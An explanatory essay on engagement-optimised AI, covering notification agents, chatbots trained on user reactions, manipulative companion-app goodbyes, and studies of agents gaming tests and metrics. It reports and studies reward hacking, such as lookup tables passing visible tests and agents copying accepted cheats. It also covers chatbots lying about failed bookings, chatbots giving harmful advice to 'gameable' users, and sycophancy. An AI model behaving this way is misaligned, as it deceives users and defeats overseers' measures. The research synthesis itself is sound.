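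A risk that low matches the version of the example in which an agent that maximises opens over a whole year still sends 20 notifications a day. Opt-outs alone would then be too rare to restrain even a far-sighted agent. But the example leaves out that real users who get too many notifications can learn to ignore them all. If they do, opens fall even when nobody changes a setting, and an agent that looks far enough ahead has a reason to send fewer. The pattern of streaks at Twitter and the delayed gain at Facebook both fit this explanation, although neither proves it.

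These tests also cover only people who had tolerated notifications so far. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) points out that users who allow notifications are more engaged than the people a platform most wants to win back. The results exclude anyone whom earlier notifications drove away, so they probably understate the harm a notification system has done over its lifetime.

Twitter's and LinkedIn's tests from 2022 are still useful evidence about how people react, but the technology has changed. Companies have gone from hand-set thresholds to agents that plan ahead, and some now use models that generate their recommendations. *HGenPush* (2026) describes one such system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. Its first version raised daily active users by 0.126%, the click-through rate by 0.998% and time in the app by 0.095%. The engineers later added signals about what people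 did after a click, which raised the share of videos watched to the end by 0.90% and the rate of likes by 0.75% compared with training on clicks alone. These signals are still measures of engagement, but they should help against notifications that exaggerate what a video offers.

Penalties for sending too many notifications have also become more common. LinkedIn's 2025 agent has one that adapts to the user, and Douyin has a penalty for opt-outs. Meta plans to make Instagram's penalties increase as a user's notifications accumulate.

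Meta also hopes to have language models rephrase notifications. In the Twitter and LinkedIn tests, the agent could only decide whether and how to deliver an existing message. An agent that also writes the message can raise its open rate without sending more messages, by making the wording more alarming or leaving out the fact the user needs. Limits on the number of notifications would not prevent this, and old logs contain no data on how people would react to wording that nobody has tried.

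## Chatbots trained on users' reactions

Chatbots already write their own messages, and some companies train them on users' reactions. This training is an obvious possible cause when a chatbot flatters people or begs them to stay, but there can be others. The clearest test is to train copies of a model that differ only in how much weight their training gives to users' reactions, then compare what they write. Meta has published a test of this kind with real users.

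### How a heart becomes a reward

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose chatbot, can press and hold a message to give it a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turned these hearts into a training reward. Only about 0.1% of messages get one, but Meta AI has so many users that this is enough data to learn from. Hearts are also clearly positive and correlate with retention. Among new users, a share of hearts 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. This link may not be causal, since people who like the chatbot may both give hearts and come back.

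Training requires a score for every response the chatbot tries out, and real users can't score them all. Meta therefore trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict hearts. The training data consisted of a million real messages, each with the preceding conversation and a label for whether the user gave a heart. The engineers added examples with hearts to bring their share to 10% of the data. They checked the predictions on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none directly optimised for hearts, and found a correlation of 0.95 between the predicted scores and the actual change in hearts.

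The chatbot's training combined this reward model with two others, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both trained on expert annotators' judgements. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. For each prompt, the chatbot generated four responses and was trained to make the one the reward model scored highest more likely. A penalty limited its drift from the original model. Meta trained three versions, changing only the weight on hearts.

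| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts in the live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In the live test, Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The baseline got about 1,000 hearts per million messages, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The size of the moderate version's gain is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of under 1% to 19%. The interval for the aggressive version is 19% to 37%.

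The helpfulness score fell by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These scores come from the helpfulness reward model, not from users in the live test, and the percentages mean little because the scale has no natural zero. The differences between scores are easier to interpret. This type of reward model, known as a Bradley–Terry model, converts them into probabilities:

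P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If Meta reports raw scores, the 0.25 gap between the baseline and the aggressive version means that annotators would prefer the baseline's response about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the gap is 0.07, and they would prefer the baseline about 52% of the time. By this measure, optimising for hearts made the chatbot only somewhat less helpful.

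### Why the chatbot learned to say goodbye

The aggressive version sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, then said it again after each further message. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

People often give a heart to close a conversation on a friendly note. In Meta's data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely to get one as the average message. The reward model picked up this association, and the chatbot learned to exploit it. This is causal Goodhart. A good conversation can lead to both a warm goodbye and a heart, but adding a goodbye does not make a conversation good. The correlation of 0.95 did not reveal the problem because it came from chatbots that had not been trained to get hearts.

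However, the goodbyes explain little of the overall gain. If goodbyes remained twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, the extra goodbyes in the aggressive version would account for only about 20 of its 280 additional hearts per million messages. Much of the rest may come from a change in tone. Han and colleagues found that the chatbot became more positive and "bubbly", and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. This change is harder to call reward hacking, since many people may simply prefer a warmer chatbot. But the reward model for hearts was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones, so a cheerful but false reply could score as well as a cheerful, true one.

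Han and colleagues saw no visible reward hacking in the moderate version, meaning no conversations in which it repeatedly said goodbye, but the share of its messages containing "bye" had already nearly tripled. To prevent the problem, they suggest optimising for hearts only when a response also scores well on helpfulness, instead of optimising a weighted sum of rewards.

### Clicks as a reward for writing notifications

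Kuaishou, the Chinese video app, decided against training a notification writer in this way. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes its system, in which a language model writes several notifications for the same video, in styles such as suspenseful, emotional or practical. A second model then picks the one likely to get the most clicks. That model learned from A/B tests in which small groups of users got different notifications for the same video, so the video's quality or its creator's popularity could not explain why one notification did better.

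The obvious next step would be to train the writing model on the second model's choices, much as Meta did with hearts. Bie and colleagues explored several ways to do this but have held off using them. They found that clicks depend heavily on eye-catching details, such as a pop idol's name or a specific number. A model rewarded for clicks could learn to include such details even when they don't match the video, and the engineers consider invented facts unacceptable in a notification. Their warning draws on their experience as practitioners, and they give no figures for how often their trials produced invented facts.

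Choosing among finished drafts puts less optimisation pressure on the writing model, because the model is not trained on which drafts were chosen. But the selection can still favour a draft that happens to contain a catchy mistake. Kuaishou's choice of training examples may reduce this risk. The engineers required a minimum click-through rate and excluded past notifications if too many people quickly stopped watching the video or gave it negative feedback. In live tests, the click-through rate rose by 14% on the notifications that the new system replaced, and daily active users rose by 0.067%. The published results do not include a measure of accuracy.

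### Chatbots that learn whom to mislead

When people can rate the same response differently, a chatbot that can tell them apart may learn to treat them differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, with users simulated by other language models. They started with a small Llama model that already had safety training. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version of the chatbot, then trained it to imitate the highest-rated ones and avoid the lowest-rated.

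In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket or a table, but the booking software returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, even though the error message included an instruction not to give false information. In another setting, users talked about their problems as they might with a therapist. A chef who had given up heroin after an overdose asked whether to take some before a critic's visit, and the trained chatbot encouraged him.

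Such behaviour emerged within a few rounds when every simulated user rewarded it. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users, whom they called "gameable", give good ratings to harmful encouragement. The chatbot also received notes about each user's character and history. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the gameable users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

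In one example, the researchers gave the trained chatbot the same message twice, with different notes about the man who sent it. He said that he had shouted at a colleague and snapped at his wife. The chatbot offered to help him explore the causes of his anger when the notes described him as independent, but told him to assert his dominance when they described him as gullible.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies:

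- **More safety training.** They mixed standard safety examples into every round, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, so the chatbot looked safer than it was.
- **Filtering the conversations.** Another language model removed conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began to talk people out of making them. It told one person who wanted a film festival pass that reading subtitles could be tiring.

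In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often failed to detect the problem. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot's scores on them were no different from the original's.

The experiment shows what this kind of training can do with good ratings for harmful advice, even when such ratings are rare. It cannot show how many real people would give them, because the researchers decided what their simulated users would reward. The booking result depends less on how the users were designed, because almost anyone might thank a chatbot for a booking if they have no way of knowing that it failed.

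### Training models to win an audience

A model can also learn from an audience's choice between two messages. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of a message, and 20 simulated people commented on both and chose the one they preferred. The researchers trained the model on the majority's choice. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They used GPT-4o to check the results for several kinds of harm and had people validate those checks.

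The table shows the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| Kind of message | Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Election | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Election | Populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
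| Social media | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Most problems became more common, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts had the largest relative increase, 189%, rising from about 17 to 49 posts out of 1,024. In Llama's posts, disinformation fell by 29%, although these posts also became more popular with the audience.

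The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was, because for sales and elections it pairs the gain in popularity from one model or training method with the increase in harm from another. Qwen's sales pitches particularly weaken the claim that models became deceptive because deception wins. After training with text feedback, its pitches beat the original model's only 50.5% of the time, yet they misrepresented products more often. Some of the increase in misrepresentation might therefore come from the additional training itself rather than the pressure to win.

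El and Zou also showed real people pairs of sales pitches from the original Llama and the version trained with text feedback. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This confirms that training on a simulated audience can make a model more persuasive to real people, but not that the false claims were what persuaded them.

*Machine Love* (2023) simulated the long-term effects on users. Artificial agents moved around a grid whose cells differed in how much they attracted the agents and how well they met the agents' needs. As an algorithm redesigned the grid to increase engagement, the agents' well-being rose at first, then fell as the grid filled with attractive cells that did little to meet their needs.

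In *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, Adorno, Moharir and Kandala (2026) simulated a lonely user who could receive short-term comfort. An agent trained on engagement provided immediate relief but did not reduce the user's underlying loneliness. This result partly reflects the simulation's design, in which repeated comfort adds to a hidden total of harm. It shows that an engagement reward would not protect people if comfort worked this way, but a simulation cannot establish whether comfort from a chatbot has this effect on real people.

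### Why GPT-4o became more flattering

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. OpenAI attributes the flattery to a combination of changes, although the case is often treated as a clear example of training on users' approval. The update added users' ratings to the training rewards, changed how the model used memory, and included newer data. OpenAI writes that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but it believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

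On OpenAI's account, user ratings could do damage without strongly rewarding flattery, by reducing the influence of a reward that discouraged it. Meta's experiment showed a similar trade-off, as helpfulness fell when hearts were given more weight. But Meta compared versions that differed only in that weight, whereas OpenAI published no comparison of the new model with and without user ratings. Its account is an informed judgement by people who could see the training data, not experimental proof.

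Chatbots can also become flattering without any data from users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) studied training in which another AI system scored the responses. This training could make the model more inclined to agree if the scoring rules treated validation, deference or a reluctance to correct people as supportive or polite. The paper also cites earlier work in which optimising Claude 2 more strongly for a model of human preferences increased some forms of flattery. A chatbot's flattery is therefore weak evidence that its maker trained it on engagement.

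OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test specifically for flattery, and the results of its other behaviour tests generally looked good. OpenAI has since said it will add a flattery test and that concerns about a model's behaviour can block a launch even when A/B test results are favourable.

### Companion apps that discourage people from leaving

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or fictional character. Most make money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they benefit when people keep talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested what six such apps do when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, for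 example by making the user feel guilty for leaving early or hinting at something they would miss.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. Flourish is a mental wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose.

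The researchers then tested whether these replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye, after which everyone was free to leave. On average, those who got a friendly goodbye stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages, while those who were told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. All five manipulative replies increased both the time people stayed and the number of messages they sent.

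Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after each of the five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer. Curiosity increased engagement only when the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In 75% of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. In a further experiment, manipulative replies to a goodbye made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, so a company that encourages such replies might eventually lose users.

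These experiments show that an agent rewarded for further messages would gain from manipulative goodbyes, but not that any of the apps learned them from such a reward. A company could have asked for this behaviour in the prompt, or a user could have created a clingy character. A language model might also be imitating dramatic scenes from fiction, which would fit replies in which the character grabs the user by the arm.

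The differences between apps do not settle the matter either. Williams and colleagues name the makers of Chai and Replika among the few companies publicly known to optimise for user feedback, but Chai had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps. The makers of the other apps may also optimise for it without saying so. Flourish's perfect record is consistent with commercial incentives being the cause, but Flourish also differs from the other apps in purpose and design.

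The effect of an engagement reward also depends on which reaction it counts. Meta's chatbot was rewarded for heart reactions and learned to end conversations too soon, while a chatbot rewarded for replies could learn to prolong them.

### What companies say they optimise

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, but the document does not say how the company will measure this. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that AI training in general still depends heavily on immediate satisfaction and neglects long-term well-being. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being, adds that retention targets and usage-based pricing reward companies when users keep having conversations, even if those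 users would be better off with fewer.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta develops the AI characters that people can talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. According to the paper, Meta optimises these models directly for engagement, measured by how regularly people use the characters and the amount of use per user. Of eight versions released after the public launch, seven increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% for regularity and 19.4% for the amount of use.

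Most of the training reward comes from annotators, who compare responses by how engaging they are. Meta also trained models to predict what users would do, for example whether they would reply within ten minutes. It uses some of these predictions to select training examples, but Nie and colleagues say it is still unclear how best to use them as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Meta's reward model scored the twelfth version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. In the live test, regularity of use barely changed and the amount of use fell by 2.9%. Training had raised the chatbot's scores on real users' prompts without making it more engaging to people. Meta now treats a rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two sets of prompts, as a warning sign.

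These checks help Meta notice when a high predicted score will not produce more engagement. They would not stop a chatbot that kept people talking by making it hard to leave, because actual engagement would increase.

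## Agents that game a number they were told to raise

A company can tell a language model to raise a number, show it how its earlier attempts scored, and have it try again. If the model then raises the number at the expense of the goal behind it, researchers call this in-context reward hacking. The context is the text a model works from, including its instructions, its earlier outputs and their results. *COBALT* (2026), a paper on models that write code, uses the term for behaviour that occurs without changing the model's weights, the values that training adjusts.

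The idea goes back to *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, which Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2024. In one of their examples, an agent writes social media posts and revises them according to the engagement they get. Engagement rises, but so does the posts' toxicity, which nobody asked for. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), attributes such cases to a loop in which an agent's actions change what it reads next, giving it repeated chances to exploit small flaws in its instructions.

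### Two kinds of refinement

Pan and colleagues distinguish two mechanisms. In output refinement, the model uses feedback to revise a piece of work. In policy refinement, it uses feedback to change how it goes about the task.

In this invented example, a library has a language model write its notifications and tells it to raise the open rate. Each week the model receives its last message and the share of people who opened it.

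| Week | Message | Open rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The novel you borrowed is due on Friday" | 15% |
| 2 | "One of your books is due soon" | 22% |
| 3 | "Your library account needs attention" | 31% |
| 4 | "Avoid a charge on your account today" | 38% |

This is output refinement. The first message gets few opens because it already contains everything the reader needs. Each revision removes some of that information or makes the message more alarming, and the last one is false for anyone whose book is not due until Friday. A librarian who compared each message only with the previous week's might well approve every change.

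Policy refinement can raise the open rate without changing the wording of any message, so someone who checks only the wording would miss it. Suppose 600 of the library's 1,000 borrowers open 40% of their notifications and the other 400 open 5%. The overall open rate is 26%. If the model stops notifying the 400, the rate rises to 40%, and those people start getting fines for books they forgot about. Or suppose the software blocks more than one promotional message a day. The model could relabel its event invitations as account notices, which have no limit.

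More recent models still do this. *Honesty to Subterfuge* found that four OpenAI models from 2024, including GPT-4o, could game their instructions just by reflecting on earlier attempts, without being trained to. In *COBALT*, researchers gave newer models feedback from faulty tests. The models could change only their own code, not the tests, and in many cases they adapted the code to the faulty feedback.

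Difficult targets may make gaming more likely. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that coding models typically attempt the task honestly first, then search the project's history for the answer if they get stuck. If the history contains nothing useful, they search the rest of the computer. A notification agent that can't reach its target with honest messages would be stuck from the start.

Memory of earlier attempts can also help an agent learn to cheat. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games and the solution hidden where they could find it. Three of the five models learned to look it up, often after several games, and almost always did so again once they had done it. The library's model also needs to remember past results to improve its messages, and that memory would preserve any trick that worked.

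### Shortcuts that agents were free to ignore

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts that agents could ignore, whereas coding tests often set tasks that agents can pass only by cheating. The agents had to build a statistical model to predict a target from 50 features. They could check their score on a public test set as often as they liked, but the researchers also scored the model on a hidden set where the shortcut didn't work.

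In the first of three tasks, the data came from many entities, such as users or devices, and each target was the sum of three parts:

y = βᵀx + bₑ + noise

The first part depends on the features x, and an honest model can learn it. The second is a fixed offset for entity e, unrelated to the features. The same entities appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up an entity's earlier targets and average them. The features account for about 40% of the variance, the offset for 40% and noise for 20%. The typical error of an honest model is therefore at least √0.6, or 0.77 standard deviations, while averaging the entity's four training values reduces it to about 0.5. The hidden set contains only new entities, so an agent has no earlier targets to look up.

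In the second task, every row in the public test had near-copies in the training data with the same target. In the third, the targets were coin flips, so an honest agent could only report that there was nothing to learn. Any score reliably above 50% had to come from fitting the public answers.

Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents about 180 times each. In half the runs, they added a validity rule, which told agents not to count an improvement that seemed to depend on leaked data, duplicates or overlapping entities. Two language models then judged whether the agent had hacked its reward in each run, and both classed 681 runs as hacking. The last column of the table gives the share of those runs in which the agent's notes identified the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid.

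| Model | Hacking, no rule | Hacking, validity rule | Shortcut noted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% | 79% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% | 21% |
| All | 60.2% | 54.0% | 59% |

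Kimi's rate is low partly because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. Rates also varied by task, from 82.5% for overlapping entities to 16.3% for coin flips.

In 291 of the 681 runs, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a good method. In another 113, it called the method invalid or questionable but submitted the result anyway. The paper reports some awareness of the problem in 92% of runs, but that includes 225 in which the agent made only general remarks about overfitting, where a model fits its test data too closely to work elsewhere.

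The validity rule reduced hacking by only 6.2 percentage points, and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the change. The rule had more effect on what agents wrote. The researchers compared matched runs with and without the rule in which the agent hacked both times. With the rule, the share of agents that explicitly questioned the method but still submitted it rose from 9.7% to 26.5%. In a smaller test, asking agents to label each experiment as valid or invalid made no difference among runs with at least one recorded experiment.

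Without the rule, an agent that looked up each entity may have interpreted a vague task sensibly. Agents were told to get the lowest error, but not that the entities would be new, and a shop that expects the same customers next month should use their purchase history. The rule removes this excuse by naming overlapping entities and duplicates, so the 54% with the rule is better evidence of reward hacking than the 60% without it.

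### More steps, more misleading scores

Even when agents don't notice a shortcut, they can raise a score without improving performance in actual use. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study that Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) reprint in *SpecBench*, measured how often this happens when an agent repeatedly revises its own code. One set of tasks involved GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. At each of 100 steps, the agent edited a kernel, measured its speed in isolation and chose which version to develop further. The researchers then built the kernel into a complete AI model and measured how fast the model trained. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was faster by itself but training was no faster, or failed.

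By this measure, 73.8% of the kernel results were reward hacking. So were 46.8% of the results on a second set of tasks, in which agents wrote programs for problems such as scheduling and packing and saw their scores on only some of the test cases. On the kernel tasks, the gap between the visible success rate and the real one grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Most of the genuine improvements seem to have come in the early steps.

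Much of this may not be cheating. If a kernel takes 2% of training time, doubling its speed saves only 1%, which measurement noise could easily hide. The study would then count a real improvement as reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues' formal definition is stricter because it requires the true reward to fall. The 73.8% is best read as the proportion of cases in which the visible number was misleading.

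In *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues studied how such gaps arise by giving agents 30 large programming tasks. Visible tests checked each feature separately, while hidden tests used the same features in combination. Deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents built features that worked separately but failed together. More capable models tended to have smaller gaps.

One of the rare exploits shows how selection can reward gaming. An agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. It first wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it wrote a 2,900-line table that matched the visible test programs to stored answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Because the search software ranked candidates by their score on the visible tests,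 it chose the table.

The earlier study also had agents review their own work for signs of reward hacking. Two versions of the review cut the hacking rate on kernels from 78.5% to about 60%, but two others did not reduce it. On the second set of tasks, one version raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%. Together with the results from *BAITBENCH*, this suggests that a company can't rely on an agent to stop itself from gaming its metric.

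### Copying a colleague's shortcut

Agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's output. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether they also learn to cheat from one another. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to fit particular test inputs, and told any agent that could not complete the task to stop and explain why.

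In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Software usually marked each entry as accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one, and as rejected if it did not. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

This comparison appears to come from live teams. A problem that led one agent to cheat would probably lead its teammates to cheat on their own, so the difference may exaggerate the effect of copying. In another experiment, Vaid controlled the number of accepted cheats in the record.

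| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example sharply increased cheating in all three models. The agents generally wrote their own version of the trick rather than copying their teammate's code.

Some agents cheated with no example to follow. Vaid told 68 agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 30 of them cheated. Of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not told this, only 4 cheated. The statement did not permit cheating, and the rule against it still applied. A company that tells a notification agent "we judge campaigns by open rate" may be giving it a similar cue.

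Rejecting cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. A rejected cheat still shows other agents a way to pass the test. Warnings in the team chat worked better. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. A warning from one honest agent cut the number to 12, and warnings from two cut it to 2. But when the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

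A notification team could easily create a similar record. Many marketing teams keep their most successful past messages as examples, with their open rates. If one of those messages is misleading, an agent asked to write the next one would see how to mislead users and that the team seems to approve of it.

Cheating carried over to new problems less consistently. When agents moved to a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32% of the others. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but no agent cheated on the second.

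Models also differ a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) showed models code from agents they had induced to cheat. According to Vaid, however, an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied those hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Most of the open-weight models in Hu's study rarely copied them, but they may have lacked the skill to carry them out. About 80% of Vaid's agents ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the exact rates may not apply to others.

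### What users report

Experiments cannot show how often agents do such things in ordinary use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about AI agents from sources such as the code-sharing site GitHub and the forum Hacker News. Of its 3,607 reports, 217 (6%) are labelled "reward hacking". The largest category is "overeagerness", at 43%. About four in five reports describe negligible or minor harm.

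Nobody has verified these reports, and a language model assigned the labels. An essay with the same title describes the whole collection as over three thousand examples of reward hacking, because it uses the term for anything from faked success to overriding a user's permissions. Many of these cases may include no evidence that a score caused the behaviour.

The collection also can't provide a rate, because it doesn't count the times agents behaved well. People who post on GitHub are mostly programmers, who can see when an agent deletes a test. Someone who gets a misleading notification can't tell that an agent wrote it to raise the open rate, so this kind of gaming is probably badly under-reported.

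### Do narrow metrics teach agents to cheat?

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) argues that AI companies train their models by optimising for imperfect numbers such as user approval, engagement, task completion and benchmark scores, and that this produces cheating, overconfidence and flattery. One of his examples is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He compares the pattern to social media companies' pursuit of growth.

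Acemoglu also suspects that training a whole model on one narrow task after another distorts its behaviour in general, though he says it is impossible to know for sure. He recommends simpler metrics that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined domains.

The chatbots that learned to say goodbye for hearts support the first part of his argument. The strongest reply is that optimising a number does not always make agents cheat more. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) repeatedly selected agents by a numeric grade. Because this might favour agents that inflate their scores, the study also measured reward hacking on GPU kernel tasks that had played no part in the selection. The rate fell from one selected agent to the next. The study covers one family of tasks and does not identify which changes lowered the rate, but the result is hard to reconcile with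 the idea that narrow metrics generally teach agents to cheat.

Acemoglu's remedies are also less straightforward than they sound. Counting opens is about as simple as a metric can be, and it is very easy to game. Confining an agent to one domain doesn't prevent gaming either, since the boat-racing agent only steered a boat and still gamed its score. Confinement could limit the damage, which is closer to what Acemoglu claims for it, because a notification agent with no other access can mislead its users but can't break into another company's computers.

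The evidence fits a more limited version of his argument, in which a metric causes trouble when it leaves out something important and the agent can raise the metric by sacrificing what was left out. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a compiler that Claude built under human supervision. It passed a standard suite of over 900 test programs but silently accepted many invalid programs. This could happen without anyone cheating, because every program in the suite was valid.

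### From code to people

The conditions that led coding agents to game their tests also exist in notification systems. The agent is told which number counts, can see what scored well before and can keep trying. Gaming is also easier in some ways. Vaid's agents had an explicit rule separating honest code from cheating, but no equally clear rule separates a lively notification from a misleading one.

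Feedback from people is slower and noisier than feedback from a test. A coding agent can rerun its tests within seconds, but a notification agent has to wait for people to look at their phones. This would slow down an agent that tried one message at a time. An app with millions of users could avoid most of the delay by sending a hundred versions at once, each to a few thousand people, and giving the agent all the results that evening.

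The coding rates do not carry over to notifications. Researchers chose those tasks to expose gaming, so a company can't infer from the 54% in *BAITBENCH* that half of its notifications will be misleading. The company also lacks the researchers' means of detecting gaming. They could run hidden tests on the finished code and know the same day whether it worked, but the company would have to find out whether the person was glad to get the notification. Even an indirect sign, such as the delayed rise in usage at Facebook, can take up to a year to appear, and an agent that revises its messages every evening could go through hundreds of rounds in that time.

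## Choosing success metrics that are hard to game

An agent that revises its messages every evening needs a number to aim for long before anyone can tell whether users benefit. The company has to choose this number in advance, and it can find many of the loopholes on paper before an agent finds them in practice. One way to do this has four steps:

1. Write the goal in words, without mentioning anything the software records. For the notification agent, it could be that users hear promptly about things they are glad to know and are otherwise left alone.
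2. Name the people who should benefit. Here they are the users, including those who have already switched notifications off. Creators and advertisers may gain too, but the agent does not work for them.
3. List the candidate measures, including any that would need new data, such as a survey.
4. For each measure, work out the cheapest way to raise it for an agent that cares nothing about the goal.

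The fourth step is the most useful. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) repeats a similar warning from earlier work at Microsoft against any measure that a team can easily improve by doing something clearly wrong for the business. The table applies the question to seven candidate metrics.

| Metric | Cheapest way to raise it | What users get |
|---|---|---|
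| Total opens | Send without limit | Constant interruptions |
| Open rate | Send almost nothing, and only to the keenest users | Silence, even when there is news they want |
| Daily active users | Send one lure a day to everyone who has not visited | A daily tease, whether or not there is news |
| Sessions | Split one visit into two | Half the news now and half later |
| Opens minus switch-offs | Hide the switch | No easy way to stop the notifications |
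| Satisfaction surveys | Ask only happy users | Nothing new |
| Incremental visits | Encourage compulsive checking | Visits they regret |

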